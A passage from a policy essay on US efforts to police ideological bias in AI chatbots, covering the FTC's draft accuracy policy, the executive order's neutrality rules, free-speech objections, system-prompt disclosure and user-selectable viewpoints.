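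Removing bias can also make a system more accurate. The health-care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for illness underestimated how sick Black patients were, and correcting it made its scores more accurate. In their comment, the State Attorneys General (2026) call efforts to remove unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of assuming that attempts to address bias make a system less accurate.

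Laws like Colorado's have little to do with how a chatbot explains the earnings gap, because they mainly concern decisions about particular people, such as job applicants. The two are connected by disparate impact, the doctrine that a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it excludes one group more often without a good reason. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In April 2025 Trump made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact, and the administration has since been removing the doctrine from its rules. The Justice Department dropped it from its regulations on federally funded programmes in December 2025, and the Department of Education did the same for schools in July 2026 (U.S. Department of Education, 2026). About 60 civil rights and education groups condemned the change for schools (Education Week, 2026).

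The comment period on the FTC's proposal closed on 31 July. The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The agency doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC interprets the law, and a court would have to agree before any company owed a penalty.

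### The case for a government role

The government has its best claim to decide when it is the buyer. An agency that pays for a chatbot to answer questions from the public can reasonably require the chatbot not to favour one party's theory of society, just as it can require plain English. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), who want the FTC to withdraw its proposal, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

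One argument for government regulation is that some users have no practical way to detect steering. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, barely half of the people who used a deliberately biased chatbot noticed the bias, and competition can't correct a fault that customers don't see. Companies have also made mistakes while trying to avoid bias. Brookings describes how Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of Founding Fathers and US senators, possibly because its developers had overcorrected for racial bias in training.

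Ordinary consumer law also applies to AI products, as Sayyed (2026) accepts in a comment on the proposal. The FTC has already acted against a company that promised a "robot lawyer" and another that overstated how well its software detected AI-written text. If a company says it never instructs its chatbot to favour a political side, and then gives such an instruction, the FTC could prove the lie from the company's own records without ruling on what causes the earnings gap.

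America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have "programmed" their models to treat progressive values as objective truth, as quoted by CyberScoop. Tests find that many chatbots lean left, but a lean can come from the training text or from raters' preferences without anyone having planned it. Test results alone don't show that the companies programmed it, which would take evidence of what they did, such as internal instructions.

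### Free speech and the missing baseline

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the FTC has no neutral standard to enforce. They think individual statements can be accurate, but that calling a whole language model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. Training a model to answer questions also involves choosing which answers are better, so there is no original, unsteered chatbot to return to.

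For example, answers to the earnings question can differ greatly in emphasis and still all be true. To decide that one of them "suppresses accuracy", the FTC would have to decide which causes should come first, a question economists haven't settled.

The three groups argue that a developer's choices are legally protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The groups imagine the same policy for newspapers. Few Americans would accept it as consumer protection if an agency announced that readers expect the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

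*Moody* doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned posts that people had written, while a chatbot composes new answers for each user. Newspaper readers also usually know more about their paper's politics than chatbot users know about a model's. That is a reason to tell users more, but it doesn't make a federal agency better at ranking the causes of the earnings gap.

The groups also find the FTC's evidence weak. The draft includes no survey of what consumers expect from chatbots. Its footnotes quote xAI advertising Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describing Claude as safe, accurate and secure, so customers already see companies making different promises. Later commissioners would also inherit the power, and could claim that a model suppresses accuracy about climate science or vaccines.

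Free-market critics reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that state AI laws are a problem. More than 1,800 AI-related laws are pending nationwide, and because a company can't build fifty versions of one chatbot, the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. But R Street wants Congress to fix that, without "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials. The Cato Institute also accepts that state laws raise free-speech problems, but urges the FTC to show restraint.

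R Street also doubts that the FTC could prove deception, since most chatbots already come with disclosure statements. That argument is weaker, because the usual notice discloses only that a chatbot can make mistakes. Someone who reads it won't expect deliberate steering, such as instructions to play down test scores.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to protect work that stops models from discriminating against users. The request is reasonable, because Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could violate consumer law. Refusing to write a racist job advertisement is very different from exaggerating the role of racism in wages, and a rule that treated them alike would mostly discourage such refusals.

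### Is the list of concepts itself political?

Critics say the government takes a side while claiming to be neutral when it lists systemic racism and intersectionality as parts of a harmful ideology. The earnings question shows that the order's wording doesn't support the stronger claim, made by some people, that it bans discussing these ideas.

| What the chatbot does | Likely result under the order |
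|---|---|
| Gives a critical race theorist's explanation because the user asked for one | Allowed, because the user prompted it |
| Mentions past exclusion and current discrimination alongside schooling and skills | Allowed, and truth-seeking arguably requires it |
| Leads with systemic racism for everyone, on secret instructions | Breaks the neutrality principle |
| Leads with systemic racism for everyone, on published instructions | Unclear |
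| Leaves out discrimination for everyone, on secret instructions | Breaks both principles, if officials apply them evenly |
| Leads with structural causes because of its training text, though nobody intended it | Probably outside the rule on intentional judgements |

The distinction between answering a user's request and steering a user unasked is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI already draw a similar one in their rules, and a socialist or a libertarian could accept it equally well.

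The list is harder to defend. All five concepts are associated with the American left, and the order includes no example from the right, such as a chatbot trained to assume that markets reward everyone fairly. The concepts share this political association but have little in common as explanations. Unconscious bias, for instance, is an individual explanation, because it attributes unequal treatment to what happens in a manager's mind.

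Some of the concepts the order names also describe real events. Intersectionality, for example, accurately describes what happened to Black women in the layoffs at General Motors, whatever anyone thinks of the wider theory. A model that avoided the idea would explain the layoffs badly and so fail the truth-seeking principle. "Systemic racism" can be a slogan or a testable claim about a particular rule, and the order doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

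The safest commercial choice for a cautious vendor is to mention structural causes less than the evidence warrants. Wrongly mentioning systemic racism and wrongly leaving it out could both break the contract, but the first error is much easier to prove. An official can point to the term in the order, while a critic of an omission has to argue that it was deliberate and ideological. Vought's decision to drop "such as DEI" reduces this pressure a little, although the order still contains the phrase.

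The FTC's draft has a similar imbalance. CyberScoop found that Anthropic appears in the footnotes more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias. The text mentions neither xAI nor Musk's interventions in Grok, although the footnotes quote Grok's advertising. Yet Grok offers one of the clearest cases of an owner changing a chatbot's answers. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix. The next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer. Musk had announced the change on X, but someone who had seen only the advertising would not have known about it.

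So the charge is partly right. The order's rule could be neutral, but companies can infer from its examples, and the FTC's, which violations the government cares about. Officials could fix much of this by deleting the list or adding examples of steering from the right.

### What companies could disclose

The government and its critics agree more about disclosure than they appear to. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation would consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about these prompts. They also favour model cards in a standard format. They object to the kind of disclaimer the FTC proposes, in which a company would have to announce that it puts an ideological goal ahead of accuracy.

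Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, and the text of a system prompt fits that description fairly well. A disclaimer such as "this chatbot puts equity ahead of accuracy" does not fit, because a company that leads with structural causes because it considers them the most accurate answer would regard the disclaimer as false.

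A published system prompt doesn't fully show a chatbot's default behavior, because much of that behavior comes from training. A company could publish a prompt that doesn't mention race and still sell a chatbot that always brings up discrimination first, or one that never brings it up, perhaps without knowing it. A rule that covers only intentional steering also gives companies a reason not to test for a slant, because a company that found one and left it in place looks more culpable than one that never checked.

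A more useful disclosure would report what the chatbot does. For example, a company could write, "When users asked 20 neutral questions about differences between groups, this model put structural causes first in 13." This would cover the effects of training as well as instructions, and the company wouldn't have to declare an ideology. The three groups think existing benchmarks are too unreliable for the government to mandate, which is probably right for now. Companies could publish such figures voluntarily, along with the questions and answers so others can check the count.

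However, disclosure is a limited remedy. In the experiments with writing assistants, warning people about bias didn't reduce its effect on them. A label may help someone decide which chatbot to use, but it is unlikely to protect them much once they are reading its answers.

### Letting users choose the lens

If no company or agency deserves to choose the analytical framework for everyone, users could choose their own. A Marxist could set a chatbot to look first at class, and a reader of Thomas Sowell could set it to look first at differences in skills and age. This respects disagreement better than a single official standard. It also keeps an error in one company's default, such as a wrong explanation of the earnings gap, from reaching every user.

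Some chatbots already come with a declared viewpoint, but a buyer can't rely on the label. Brookings tested seven chatbots, including two from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya scored as the most right-wing of the seven, but when the researchers asked it each question three times, its answers differed for 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Trump's platform Truth Social, cited the same few conservative outlets for every question but scored on the left in both quizzes. A conservative who trusted those citations could mistake its liberal answers for conservative ones. Truth Search runs on technology from the search company Perplexity, and Truth Social seems to have changed little besides the sources.

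The larger worry is that people will hear only what they already believe. Brookings notes that people tend to prefer models that agree with them, and fears that partisan chatbots will deepen existing public divisions. A preference in a study doesn't prove that people will switch chatbots because of it, and most may care more about how well a chatbot handles practical tasks. But the risk is serious for questions about disparities, because someone who has heard only one explanation has no obvious reason to choose another.

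How much people hear of the other side depends partly on when they choose a viewpoint. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 users, half of whom blame the earnings gap on discrimination and half on skills. If the company asks everyone to pick a viewpoint at sign-up, and 80% pick their own, 800 people will get the explanation they already believed. If it starts by showing everyone both explanations, and 10% later switch to a single viewpoint, 900 people will see both. Users have the same freedom to choose in either case.

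A menu of lenses doesn't remove the company's influence either, because the company still writes the list and chooses the default for users who never open it. A menu with only "progressive" and "conservative" would leave out people who put class before race, and it would make users choose a political side when the question is about causes. The labels "focus on institutions", "focus on individual choices" and "focus on class" would describe the answers better. None of these settings should change the facts, so a user who chooses "focus on individual choices" and asks whether employers discriminate should still learn about matched-application studies.

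Businesses that deploy chatbots need a stricter rule than users do, because they choose for other people. A visitor to a socialist magazine's website can guess its chatbot's outlook, but a pupil using a school's homework helper can't, and may not know that the school has set it to lead with explanations based on personal effort or on systemic racism. The exception in Trump's order offers a sensible test, which is whether the judgement is accessible to the end user. The setting would fail that test if the school knew about it but the pupil had no way to find out.

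A chatbot using a lens the user chose could also mention the best evidence against that emphasis. For instance, after explaining the earnings gap in terms of class, it could add that Black men earn less than white men whose parents had the same income. The user would still get the explanation they asked for, plus a fact that might lead them to ask for another explanation.
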